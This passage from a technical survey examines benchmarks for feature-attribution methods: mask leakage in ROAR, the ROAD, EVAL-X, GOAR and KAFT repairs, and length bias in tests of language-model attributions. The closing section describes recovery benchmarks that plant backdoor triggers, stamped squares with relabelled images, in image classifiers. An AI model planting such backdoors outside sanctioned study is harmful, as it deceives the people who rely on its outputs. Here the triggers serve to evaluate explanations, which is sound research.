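Except in the first row, the outcomes still differ from the feature information. With the guessing mask, the feature information is a full bit, although half the images no longer contain any trace of a bar. This is because feature information assumes a reader who knows the mask. If the image is black and the mask covered the left column, such a reader can conclude that the bar must have been there. The two matching pixels earlier showed the same effect. Conditioning on the mask removes what the mask reveals by itself but adds what it reveals in combination with the image.

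It is debatable whether feature information is the right target. As a measure of how much visible evidence survived, 0.5 bits is arguably the better answer in the last row, because half the images still show a bar. Both quantities rank the three methods correctly here, which is the main requirement for a benchmark. Only the outcome with the grey fill does not rank them correctly.

### From bits to accuracy

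Benchmarks report accuracy rather than bits. For two equally likely classes, Rong and colleagues give limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier:

(1 + I)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I)

I stands for I(x′;C), and H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The inverse on the right returns the value of p between one half and one. The upper limit is derived for features with a countable number of possible values, which covers digital images.

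With 0.1 bits of information about the side, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from 55% to about 68%. The black-filled images are at the bottom of this range because one image in ten reveals the side for certain and the other nine reveal nothing. If the same 0.1 bits came from an equally weak hint in every image, the best possible accuracy would be about 68%.

The ranges overlap, so more information does not guarantee higher accuracy. An outcome of 0.3 bits might allow only 65% accuracy. Rong and colleagues say that higher mutual information almost always leads to higher accuracy, so they use each as a proxy for the other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* likewise treats the ROAR score as a proxy for the outcome. This substitution is reasonable for large differences, but when two attribution methods are a percentage point or two apart, the theory doesn't determine which one left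 more information behind.

### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They computed masks with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network), each in its plain form and in three versions that combine maps from noisy copies of the image. They then trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the masks alone, so its input for each image was a map of ones and zeros with no pixel values.

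With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, this network reached almost 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the full photographs reached about 85%. Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For ten equally common classes, 80% accuracy means the masks carry at least about 2 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class.

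In the second experiment, which concerned the mitigator, Rong and colleagues replaced random pixels and trained a small network, with only three convolutional layers, to label each pixel as original or filled. With a constant fill, the network made almost no errors. The mask is therefore easy to recover, so the mitigator must be close to zero and nearly all of the mask information counts towards the outcome.

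Together, the two results are strong evidence that a large part of ROAR's scores on CIFAR-10 comes from the masks. Rong and colleagues go further and conclude that the feature values play no important role in the evaluation. This is true if feature information means only what the pixels add once the mask is known, as it does in the identity. But the remaining pixels may well contain much of the same information as the mask, and the experiment does not measure what a network could learn from them alone if the mask were hidden.

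Like the mask-only result, the accuracy of the retrained networks suggests leakage. With the grey fill and the same attribution, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy fell only from 74.9% with the top-ranked 10% of pixels removed to 73.7% with 70% removed. Such a small drop would normally mean that the attribution had failed to find anything important, but it could also occur because the masks at every level reveal the class to the network.

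These accuracies are also slightly lower than the mask-only network's, although the filled images contain the mask plus some original pixels. An ideal classifier could not do worse with more information, so the retrained networks did not extract everything that is possible in theory, probably because the mask was harder to use when mixed with original pixels.

The leak raises accuracy in either order of removal, so an attribution method whose masks reveal unusually much about the class should do badly under MoRF and well under LeRF. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF, and its masks were the ones that allowed almost 80% accuracy. Leakage could explain these rankings, but they could also arise if the method is better at finding irrelevant pixels than at finding the most important ones.

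Under LeRF, an attribution could get the best possible score by leaking the class. Rong and colleagues describe one that masks pixels starting from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained model would classify perfectly from the position of the fill, even though the attribution would not be a sensible measure of importance. Leakage may also partly explain why all methods scored so similarly on Hooker and colleagues' keep-and-retrain test, which removes pixels in this order. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the accuracy of Rong and colleagues' retrained networks stayed between about 77% and 81% at every level of this test.

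### Where the information in a mask comes from

A mask computed only from an image and a fixed model can reveal the class in two ways, although it cannot contain information about the class that the image lacked. First, it can move information from the removed pixels into their outline. The outline of an aeroplane, for example, remains recognisable after every pixel of the aeroplane has been removed. Second, the mask may depend on the prediction that the attribution is meant to explain, because the gradients for "cat" and for "truck" can highlight different places in the same image. The mask then reveals the original classifier's prediction. Rong and colleagues do not separate these two effects in their experiment, but they note that other researchers had already found explanation methods that encode the prediction in the choice of features.

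If the attribution explains the true label rather than the model's own prediction, even that limit disappears, because the mask can then reveal a label that could not be inferred from the image. This may be relevant to *Attribution Mask* (2021), which used attributions to filter both the training and the test images, trained a new network from scratch on what was left, and reached 100% accuracy on the test set. The paper credits the removal of irrelevant features, but leakage through the masks could produce the same accuracy, especially if the attributions used the true labels.

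Text has the same problem. Recursive ROAR recomputes the attribution after each round of removal and retraining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that Recursive ROAR's scores vary more than those of a method without retraining, and suggests that the likely cause is leakage of the correct label, which makes the curve swing up and down.

A mask can also affect ROAR without leaking anything. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compares two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a data set of bird photographs. One removes scattered pixels and the other a rectangle of the same total area. Neither depends on the image, so neither contains information about the class.

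| Share of pixels removed | Retrained accuracy, scattered pixels | Retrained accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle removes whole parts of the bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours with much the same colours. In the identity, the mask information is zero in both columns, but the feature information differs. The shape of a mask therefore affects ROAR in two separate ways, and a fill that stopped the leak would not remove this second effect.

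Comparing an attribution with a random baseline has two problems. A random mask does not leak information about the class, so a good attribution may look worse than random only because its masks do. The baseline also changes by more than 50 percentage points depending on whether the random pixels are scattered or in one block.

### Models that have never seen a mask

This argument applies to classifiers trained on masked images. Many benchmarks, including the deletion metric and AOPC, instead use the original model. That model was trained before the masks were computed, so it could not have learned which mask outlines go with which classes.

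The identity still holds for the filled images, but it says less about this model's score. The upper limit on accuracy applies to every classifier. The lower limit applies only to the best possible one, and a fixed model can be far below it. Rong and colleagues' results with a grey fill, removing the most relevant pixels first, show how far:

| Attribution method | Pixels removed | Retrained model | Fixed model |
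|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 10% | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 50% | 73.4% | 48.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 90% | 68.0% | 44.4% |

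When 90% of the pixels were replaced with grey using Integrated Gradients, the fixed model did barely better than guessing, while a retrained model classified 65% of the same images correctly. The fixed model could not use whatever information the masks revealed about the class.

For such a model, the pattern of removed pixels is mainly an unfamiliar object in the picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a fixed ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They divided each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked them out either in random order or starting with the most important. Averaged over all levels of masking, accuracy was 18% with the random order and 34% when the most important squares were removed first. A removal test, which rewards larger drops in accuracy, would therefore score the random ranking above the informed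 one.

They attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword puzzle, both of which are ImageNet classes. Important squares tend to lie next to each other and form a patch, which looks less like either. When they divided the images into irregular segments instead, the expected order returned, with 40% accuracy after random removal and 12% after removing the most important segments first.

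*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses the term missingness bias for such systematic shifts in a fixed model's predictions. The shape of the mask causes errors in this case without revealing the correct class. Missingness bias is part of the distribution-shift problem that retraining was meant to solve.

Leakage can affect fixed models too. Balasubramanian and Feizi also masked out whole objects along their outlines, which can reveal the class because a black patch in the shape of sunglasses looks a lot like sunglasses. To isolate the effect of shape, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. They compared black and grey fills with their own technique, layer masking, which adjusts each layer of the network so that it processes only the unmasked region.

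For sunglasses and obelisks, masking the object reduced accuracy much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was recognising the outline. The colour probably helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The comparison is imperfect because moving the quarters uncovers parts of the object. For some other classes, the fill caused errors. With black fill, for example, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

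The nine-pixel classifier, with weights of 4, 3 and 2 on the left and −1 for each pixel on the right, can answer wrongly when the mask misses the bar. A white bar on the left gives a total of 9 ("left"), and one on the right gives −3 ("right"). Painting the bar grey halves these totals to 4.5 and −1.5, so both answers are still correct. If the mask greys the opposite column instead, a bar on the left gives 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, which is also correct, but a bar on the right gives 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, and the classifier wrongly answers "left".

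The attribution that always finds the bar therefore leaves accuracy at 100%, the one that finds it 90% of the time leaves 95%, and the one that guesses leaves 75%. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution, so the test ranks the three methods in reverse order. This happens without retraining. The classifier has learned nothing about masks and responds to a grey column as it would to a faint bar.

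Something similar may explain why the fixed model in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 44% accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels remaining after removal based on Guided Backpropagation's ranking. The remaining pixels might contain real evidence, or the grey area might form a recognisable shape. When Rong and colleagues replaced the grey with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, which makes the outline harder to see, accuracy fell to 33%. With Integrated Gradients, the same change raised accuracy from 11% to 25%. The grey shapes may have helped the model classify images with Guided Backpropagation and made classification harder with Integrated Gradients, but this is weak evidence because interpolation also changes the content of the image.

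The original model's training matters too. Many developers now cover random parts of the training images with grey patches to make a network more robust. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained this way and found that it handled grey regions much better, but apparently still used the shape of the mask for classes such as sunglasses. Such a network was not trained on masks made by an attribution method, so it has not learned what they reveal. It is also less likely than an ordinary network to classify a set of grey squares as a maze.

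### Which benchmarks the leak affects most

The argument applies most strongly to ROAR and keep-and-retrain when they use a constant fill. Both benchmarks train a new model on inputs masked according to the attribution method under test. The constant fill makes the masks easy to detect, and training favors using any information they carry about the class. This leakage should be greatest in tasks where an object's position or outline identifies its class.

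DiffROAR also retrains the model, and its subtraction cancels the leakage only if the top-ranked and bottom-ranked masks reveal the same amount about the class. Leakage is still possible even though DiffROAR's results agree whether the removed pixels are filled with noise or with black, because a network can learn to recognise patches of either.

For deletion, AOPC and other tests that keep the original model, leakage is a smaller concern than the strangeness of the altered images. Rong and colleagues still list the work of Petsiuk and colleagues, who do not retrain the model, among the evaluations that leakage fundamentally influences. Later papers also apply the argument beyond tests that retrain. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites leakage through the shape of the removed pixels as the reason for adding another benchmark to the standard insertion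 and deletion tests. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for recovery over removal in general.

The CIFAR-10 experiments show that the information is present and that a network trained on masks can use it, but they do not support such a broad claim. For the claim to hold, a fixed model would also have to respond to the outline in the right way, as with the sunglasses or the faint grey bar, and researchers would need to demonstrate this for the particular model and fill. In Petsiuk and colleagues' balloon example, a fixed model responds to an outline that has nothing to do with the correct class.

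Retraining thus replaces distribution shift with leakage. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) trace the leakage to the training masks, which the attribution method under test generates. Training on randomly masked images also adapts a model to missing pixels, but random masks contain no information about the class.

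## Attempts to repair perturbation-based benchmarks

Feature removal leaks information because the mask reveals the class, the filled image reveals the mask, and the model has learned to associate masks with classes. Training on random masks prevents the model from learning this association. ROAD (remove and debias), a benchmark by Rong and colleagues, instead tries to hide the mask with a fill that makes it hard to tell which pixels are missing. Later repairs address faults that would remain even if nothing leaked.

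### Hiding the mask

In the information identity, mask information does no harm if the mitigator is equally large. The gap between the two depends on how much the filled image reveals about the mask:

I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′) = I(x′;M) − I(x′;M|C)

Rong and colleagues therefore look for a fill that makes the last term zero and I(x′;M) as small as possible. They call this minimally revealing imputation. The evaluation outcome is then approximately the feature information. They would like I(x′;M) to be zero too, but an image and a mask that both depend on the class generally share some information about it.

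The condition can fail even when masked pixels are indistinguishable from the background. Black paint hides the masked column this way in the nine-pixel images, but for the mask that finds the bar 90% of the time, the image still contains 0.1 bits about the mask, and 0.47 bits for someone who knows the side. This is because when the bar is visible, the mask must be elsewhere. Of the three masks in that example, only the one that always finds the bar meets the condition exactly. ROAD can therefore only approximate the condition on real images.

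The fill itself, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the centre pixel is missing from a nine-pixel image with a white bar on the left. One direct neighbour and two diagonal ones are white, and the rest are black, so the estimate is 1/6 + 2/12 = 1/3. The originally black pixel becomes dark grey. Rong and colleagues then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without this noise, a network could learn to detect filled pixels because they exactly equal the weighted average of their neighbours.

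If two missing pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation. Take two pixels, a and b, on either side of a sharp vertical edge in a larger image, with white to the left and black to the right:

a = 2/3 + b/6

b = 1/6 + a/6

The solution is a = 5/7 and b = 2/7, so the fill softens the edge from 1 and 0 to about 0.71 and 0.29. A large gap gives one equation per missing pixel. Each equation involves only that pixel and its neighbours, so the system is sparse and a computer can solve it quickly even for thousands of pixels.

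This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The network that could detect a constant fill almost without error made many more mistakes with this fill, though it did not hide the removed pixels perfectly.

### Consistency and cost

To test ROAD, Rong and colleagues ranked their eight attribution methods under different set-ups and compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means full agreement.

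| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows show why ROAD skips retraining. If the retrained and original models rank the methods in nearly the same order, retraining adds little. Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD on the same hardware. Rong and colleagues also trained over 1,000 models on Food-101, a data set of larger photographs, and report that the results support those on CIFAR-10.

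They suggest that leakage may have caused much of the earlier disagreement between MoRF and LeRF, but the second row of the table makes this doubtful. With a constant fill, the two orders disagreed just as much for the fixed model, which had never learned what the masks mean. The new fill must help that model in some other way, most likely by producing less unfamiliar images. It may therefore reduce both leakage and unfamiliarity, and the correlations cannot show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

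These results also do not show that the new ranking is correct. A benchmark that always ranked attribution methods alphabetically would score 1 in every row. With retraining, an attribution that ignores the model and marks whatever is generally informative about the class could also do well in both removal orders, because removing its top pixels destroys evidence and removing its bottom pixels does not. Rong and colleagues write that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since the two orders may reward different strengths.

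ROAD reduces the leak and removes most of the computation. It does not solve the problem of redundancy and can make it worse. If the missing pixels are scattered, their neighbours supply good estimates, so the fill partly restores the evidence the test was supposed to remove. Large gaps become smooth patches that are still unlike ordinary photographs. The fill also assumes that neighbouring features are similar, which is true of pixels but not of table columns.

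### Explanations that encode the answer

An explanation, and not just the benchmark, can be at fault if its choice of features itself reveals the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in methods that train two networks together. A selector network receives the whole input and chooses a few features, which serve as the explanation. A predictor network receives only those features and has to predict the class.

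One such method, L2X, learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. No single pixel contains that much evidence. The selector had already classified the digit and used the position of the chosen pixel to signal the class to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this behaviour. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every additional feature, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

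The nine-pixel images show how this differs from leakage in a benchmark. An explainer could select the top pixel of the middle column when the bar is on the left and the bottom pixel when it is on the right. Both pixels are always black, so neither is evidence of the class, and a sound benchmark should fail this explanation. Keep-and-retrain would give it a perfect score because the new model would learn to infer the class from which pixel was kept. ROAR makes the opposite error when it fails the correct attribution, which marks the bar, because the retrained model can predict the class from the grey column. A better benchmark would correct the score of the second explanation, but it could only show that the first is faulty.

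EVAL-X, the benchmark that Jethani and colleagues propose, can expose it. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature has an independent 50% chance of being masked, then give it the features that the explanation selects. As in F-Fidelity, the training masks are random, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. With unlimited data and perfect training, the evaluator would give the probability of each class based only on the values of the visible features. For the explainer that uses the middle column, that probability is 50%.

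On handwritten digits, the difference is large:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE also trains both networks together. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, just as the evaluator is trained. This gives REAL-X an advantage on the test, but L2X's fall to roughly the level of guessing does not depend on the comparison with REAL-X. Two radiologists also compared the methods on 50 chest X-rays and nearly always ranked REAL-X first, though their rankings reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

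EVAL-X removes leakage through the shape of the mask and needs only one additional model for all the attributions under test. Training on masked inputs also reduces distribution shift, though less than the formula suggests. When each of 784 pixels has a 50% chance of staying visible, nearly every training mask leaves between 350 and 434 pixels visible. A mask that leaves one pixel, or 80, is very different, so some distribution shift remains at the levels that benchmarks often test. Jethani and colleagues compared their evaluator with models trained separately for each subset of features and found similar results, but that comparison is only practical when there are few subsets.

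The other limitation is redundancy. If an attribution correctly masks a bar on the left, the evaluator still receives the black right-hand column, which in this data set means that the bar is on the left. The evaluator therefore answers correctly whether the mask covers the bar or misses it, and the test still can't separate the perfect attribution from the coin toss. No information has leaked through the mask, because the remaining pixels themselves determine the side, even if the classifier under study never uses them. Training the evaluator to predict that classifier's outputs instead of the labels would not help, because the right-hand column predicts those outputs equally well.

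Some tabular benchmarks avoid the leak more simply. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses ROAR on records of income and credit-card default, with a constant fill and full retraining, but first averages the attributions over all the training examples. It then removes the same columns from every record, so the mask carries no information about the class and I(C;M) = 0 whatever the fill. However, the test evaluates only a single ranking for the whole data set, not explanations of individual predictions.

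### When the explanation knows the label

Random training masks do not prevent every kind of encoding. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, examine methods that compute a separate attribution for each class, such as SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. If a benchmark computes the attribution for the true label, features that count against that label get low scores and are not selected. The selected features can then predict the label better than the full input does.

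Their example is a discharge summary that contains the words "denies chest pain". Given the full text, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. If the patient did return, the attribution for the true label scores well for raising the probability of the right answer, although it did so by omitting relevant evidence. Even a perfect evaluator would give this score, because the fault is in how the attribution method selects words.

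A class-independent attribution, one computed from the input alone, cannot inflate the average score in this way. Explaining the model's predicted label instead of the true one makes the attribution class-independent, since the prediction is itself computed from the input. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death and the explanation highlights only the evidence that raises the risk, a doctor who reads only the highlighted passages will miss the evidence that lowers it.

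Jethani and colleagues therefore favour "distribution-aware" methods, which look for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. They prove that such a method achieves the best possible score on their benchmark, which adds features in order of importance and measures the likelihood of the true label. This result does not show that a distribution-aware method is more faithful to a model in any other sense.

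Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding, based on conditional dependence, in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if its selection of features provides information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide.

The middle-column explainer encodes, because the selected pixel is always black and only its position reveals the answer. The hospital explanation also encodes, because the decision to omit "denies" depended on the label. An attribution that always selects the white bar does not encode, because the bar's position already identifies the side and knowing that the attribution selected it adds nothing. ROAR with a grey fill scores this attribution incorrectly, so a benchmark can leak even when the explanation does not encode. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated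 by a large language model, which suggests the problem is not confined to selectors trained for the purpose.

### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

Benchmarks that hide the mask or change the evaluator still remove each pixel either completely or not at all. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that this discards most of the information in an attribution.

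Two images of two pixels each, A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 2), belong to different classes. One attribution gives B's pixels the scores (1, 2), which is exactly the direction in which the images differ, and another gives them (2, 1). ROAR with black fill removes the highest-scoring pixel first, so it removes B's pixels in opposite orders for the two attributions. In either order, B differs from A until both pixels are gone. A retrained model can therefore tell the images apart until that point, and the two attributions get the same ROAR score.

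GOAR instead treats the attribution as a direction and moves the image in the opposite direction. Subtracting (1, 2) from B gives (0, 0), which is identical to A, so no model could distinguish the two. Subtracting (2, 1) gives (−1, 1), which still differs from A. GOAR therefore ranks (1, 2), the better attribution, above (2, 1).

On real images, subtracting an attribution leaves a faint pattern that a retrained model can use to identify the class, so information leaks through the texture of the image instead of the shape of the mask. Park and colleagues remove this pattern with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. They add a little noise to the shifted image and use the generator to denoise it. They then retrain the model and count an image as misclassified if the model has got it wrong at any strength of shift so far, because shifting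 an image too far can make it recognisable again.

When they omitted the clean-up, every attribution method scored below a random one, and the retrained models' gradient maps showed grid-like patterns in place of the original features. This is good evidence that the leak can occur without any mask, and that the clean-up is mainly what prevents it.

Park and colleagues then tested GOAR where they knew the right answer. They generated points with 64 features around two centres, took the true direction between the classes, and mixed in more and more noise. GOAR's scores worsened as the direction got noisier, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level. On tabular data, they used OpenXAI, which compares attributions with the features of an interpretable model such as logistic regression. The table shows how closely each benchmark's scores followed the overlap between an attribution's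 top features and the true ones:

| Data set | GOAR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.97 | −0.75 |
| Heloc | +0.95 | −0.63 |
| Synthetic | +0.66 | −0.87 |

The negative numbers mean that ROAR tended to prefer the attributions with less overlap. EVAL-X also had mostly negative correlations.

GOAR and the reference answers may share a definition of importance, which would make these results less decisive than they look. For logistic regression, the obvious reference is the list of weights, which is also the direction of the gradient. Moving an image along the gradient is the fastest way to lower a linear score. In the faint-bar example, a shift of length 1 lowers the score by 5.66 along the weights and by 4.54 along weight times value. Painting pixels black favors weight times value instead. GOAR has therefore replaced one built-in definition with the other, which may be why plain gradients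 and SmoothGrad rank highest in all of its tests on real data.

Park and colleagues concede that removing pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, which is what many users of attribution maps want. GOAR also still retrains the model, so doubts remain about whether the retrained model is the right one to evaluate. Patterns that vary slowly across an image can survive the clean-up. The extra computing time is modest on small images, at three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10, but each new domain needs its own generator.

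### Negative scores and partial retraining

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI, January 2026) traces ROAR's odd results to a different cause, which it calls the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores, which count against the class, stay in the image until the end. Some of these are highly informative, and a retrained model can use them even though the attribution described their role correctly.

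A feature can even be part of the object being classified and still get a negative attribution score. Suppose a classifier gives "kite" a raw score of 2 and "umbrella" 0, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for "kite". A patch of bright fabric adds 1 to "kite" and 2 to "umbrella", so the scores become 3 and 2 and the probability of "kite" falls to 73%. The patch supports both classes but supports the wrong one more, so its attribution for the probability of "kite" should be negative. Yet once ROAR has removed everything else, the patch may be the best remaining evidence of a kite.

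The direct remedy is to rank features by absolute value. In one test, this brought the retrained model's accuracy 6% below the result of random removal, which supports the diagnosis. Ranking by absolute value does not help with redundant features that the original model ignored, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. The benchmark then tests whether the top-ranked features are useful, rather than whether the attribution covers all the evidence in the data.

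They also retrain as little as possible. In KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only the explained network's final layer, which turns the internal representation into class scores, and freeze the rest. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. Keeping most of the original model intact also addresses the old objection that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one it is supposed to explain.

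To summarise each method, Cai and colleagues measure the gap between accuracy when the top-ranked features stay and accuracy when the features with the largest absolute scores go. A larger gap is better:

| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
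| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

In the first three rows, ROAR ranked all three methods below random, and their order varied between data sets. The new benchmark ranks them in the same order each time: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient. Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds and treat the match as evidence that the benchmark works.

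The last row weakens that argument. On the Swin transformer, an image classifier with a different architecture, Integrated Gradients did little better than random. Cai and colleagues now blame the attribution method, suggesting that the output hardly changes along most of the path from baseline to input, or that features cancel each other out. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)² and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero at (1, 1), because they are equal all along the path. A version that averages over noisy paths scored 30.1 on the transformer, which makes the explanation plausible. But if the expected ranking confirms the benchmark, an unexpected one should count at least partly against it.

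The set-up may also favour Integrated Gradients, since the fill is the same baseline that the method uses. Cai and colleagues consider this a virtue and criticise ROAD and GOAR for separating the fill from the baseline. They argue that an attribution measured relative to black should be judged by replacing pixels with black. This is consistent, but a constant fill is also the easiest to detect.

This matters because leakage helps an attribution most when the top-ranked features are kept. The main experiments do not measure how well a model could classify from the masks alone. Freezing the inner layers should limit the problem, because the network cannot develop new detectors for outlines, but it could still adjust its final layer to use outlines it already responds to. The Sign issue and leakage could both have contributed to ROAR's poor results. For methods that square their scores, leakage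 can explain the results but the Sign issue cannot, because squared scores have no negative values.

### Removing the same amount

For language models, a simpler fault can distort the comparison: the test removes more of the input for some attributions than for others. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this fault in two "soft" tests, which treat each word's score as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the word's internal representation to zero. The comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. Both tests then measure how far the model's next-word predictions change.

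A method that gives high scores to words in general therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the standard gradient methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores also beat all of those methods on sufficiency, with 0.132 against at most 0.089, apparently because the model received about four times as many words.

Huang and Chan's remedy raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.36. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. The benchmark repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

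With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models, averaged over five data sets. The correction helped less with comprehensiveness, where random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan do not determine whether the models need that much context to perform the task or whether the attributions rank the top words in the wrong order.

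Their repair makes the amount of removal comparable, but not its effect. They acknowledge that a text with zeroed-out words is still unlike anything in the training data. Raising scores to a power also preserves differences in how evenly methods spread their scores, so the test evaluates the scores as probabilities and not just their ranking. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, is designed to produce scores that can be used as probabilities, and it had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. They warn that it may do worse on tests that depend on a few top-ranked words.

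This fault is separate from leakage. The language model is fixed and has not learned from any masks. A benchmark can also keep the number of words equal while their positions still reveal the answer. Image benchmarks that cut every ranking at the same k control the amount of removal but still leak information.

### Rebuilding the prediction

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, evaluate explanations without removing features. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the features and check how closely the total reproduces the model's output on unseen data. Because this requires no replacement values or retraining, neither distribution shift from missing features nor leakage through a mask can affect the result.

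Selbæk and Hammer tested the idea on 13 real data sets and nine synthetic designs. The best method depended on whether the features were related. With independent features, partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average output changes as one feature varies, did slightly better than SHAP. They prove that adding up these curves gives the best possible additive summary in that case. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. They also found that some widely used quality metrics gave a deliberately damaged explanation a higher score than the intact one.

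The test requires an explanation that can be written as a function of the features, so it suits tables better than pixel maps. An explanation can also reproduce the model's output without identifying its cause. If two columns in a table always have the same value and the model reads only the first, an explanation that credits the second will still predict the output perfectly.

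## How recovery-based benchmarks work

Recovery-based benchmarks use a planted trigger, such as a white square on a photograph of a dog, as ground truth for attributions. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used such triggers to test seven attribution methods. BackX, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, keeps the same central operation but selects the pixels differently and measures the result more finely.

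### A trigger in a known place

Lin and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, stamped a trigger on some of them and changed the labels of those images to a target class. Let x be the clean photograph, v the trigger pattern, and S* a map with a one for each pixel of the trigger and a zero for the rest. The marked photograph is

x̃ = x ⊙ (1 − S*) + v ⊙ S*

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the marked photograph takes the trigger's pixels from v and all the others from x. A network trained on a mixture of clean and marked images classifies clean images much as before, but assigns marked images to the target class. In one example, a yellow square makes the network classify a picture of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The attribution map for this classification highlighted the hay but not the square.

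A single trigger might suit some attribution methods better than others, so Lin and colleagues trained 36 networks using three architectures. Half respond to a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half have eight target classes each, and each class has a trigger with its own colour, texture or shape.

Occlusion, the 2013 method that moves a covering patch over the image in fixed steps, overlapped far better with triggers in the corner than with triggers at random positions. With the largest square and the VGG-16 network, its overlap score was 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions, where 1 is a perfect match. Lin and colleagues explain that the fixed steps do not line up with a randomly placed trigger. A benchmark that placed every trigger in the corner would have overrated Occlusion.

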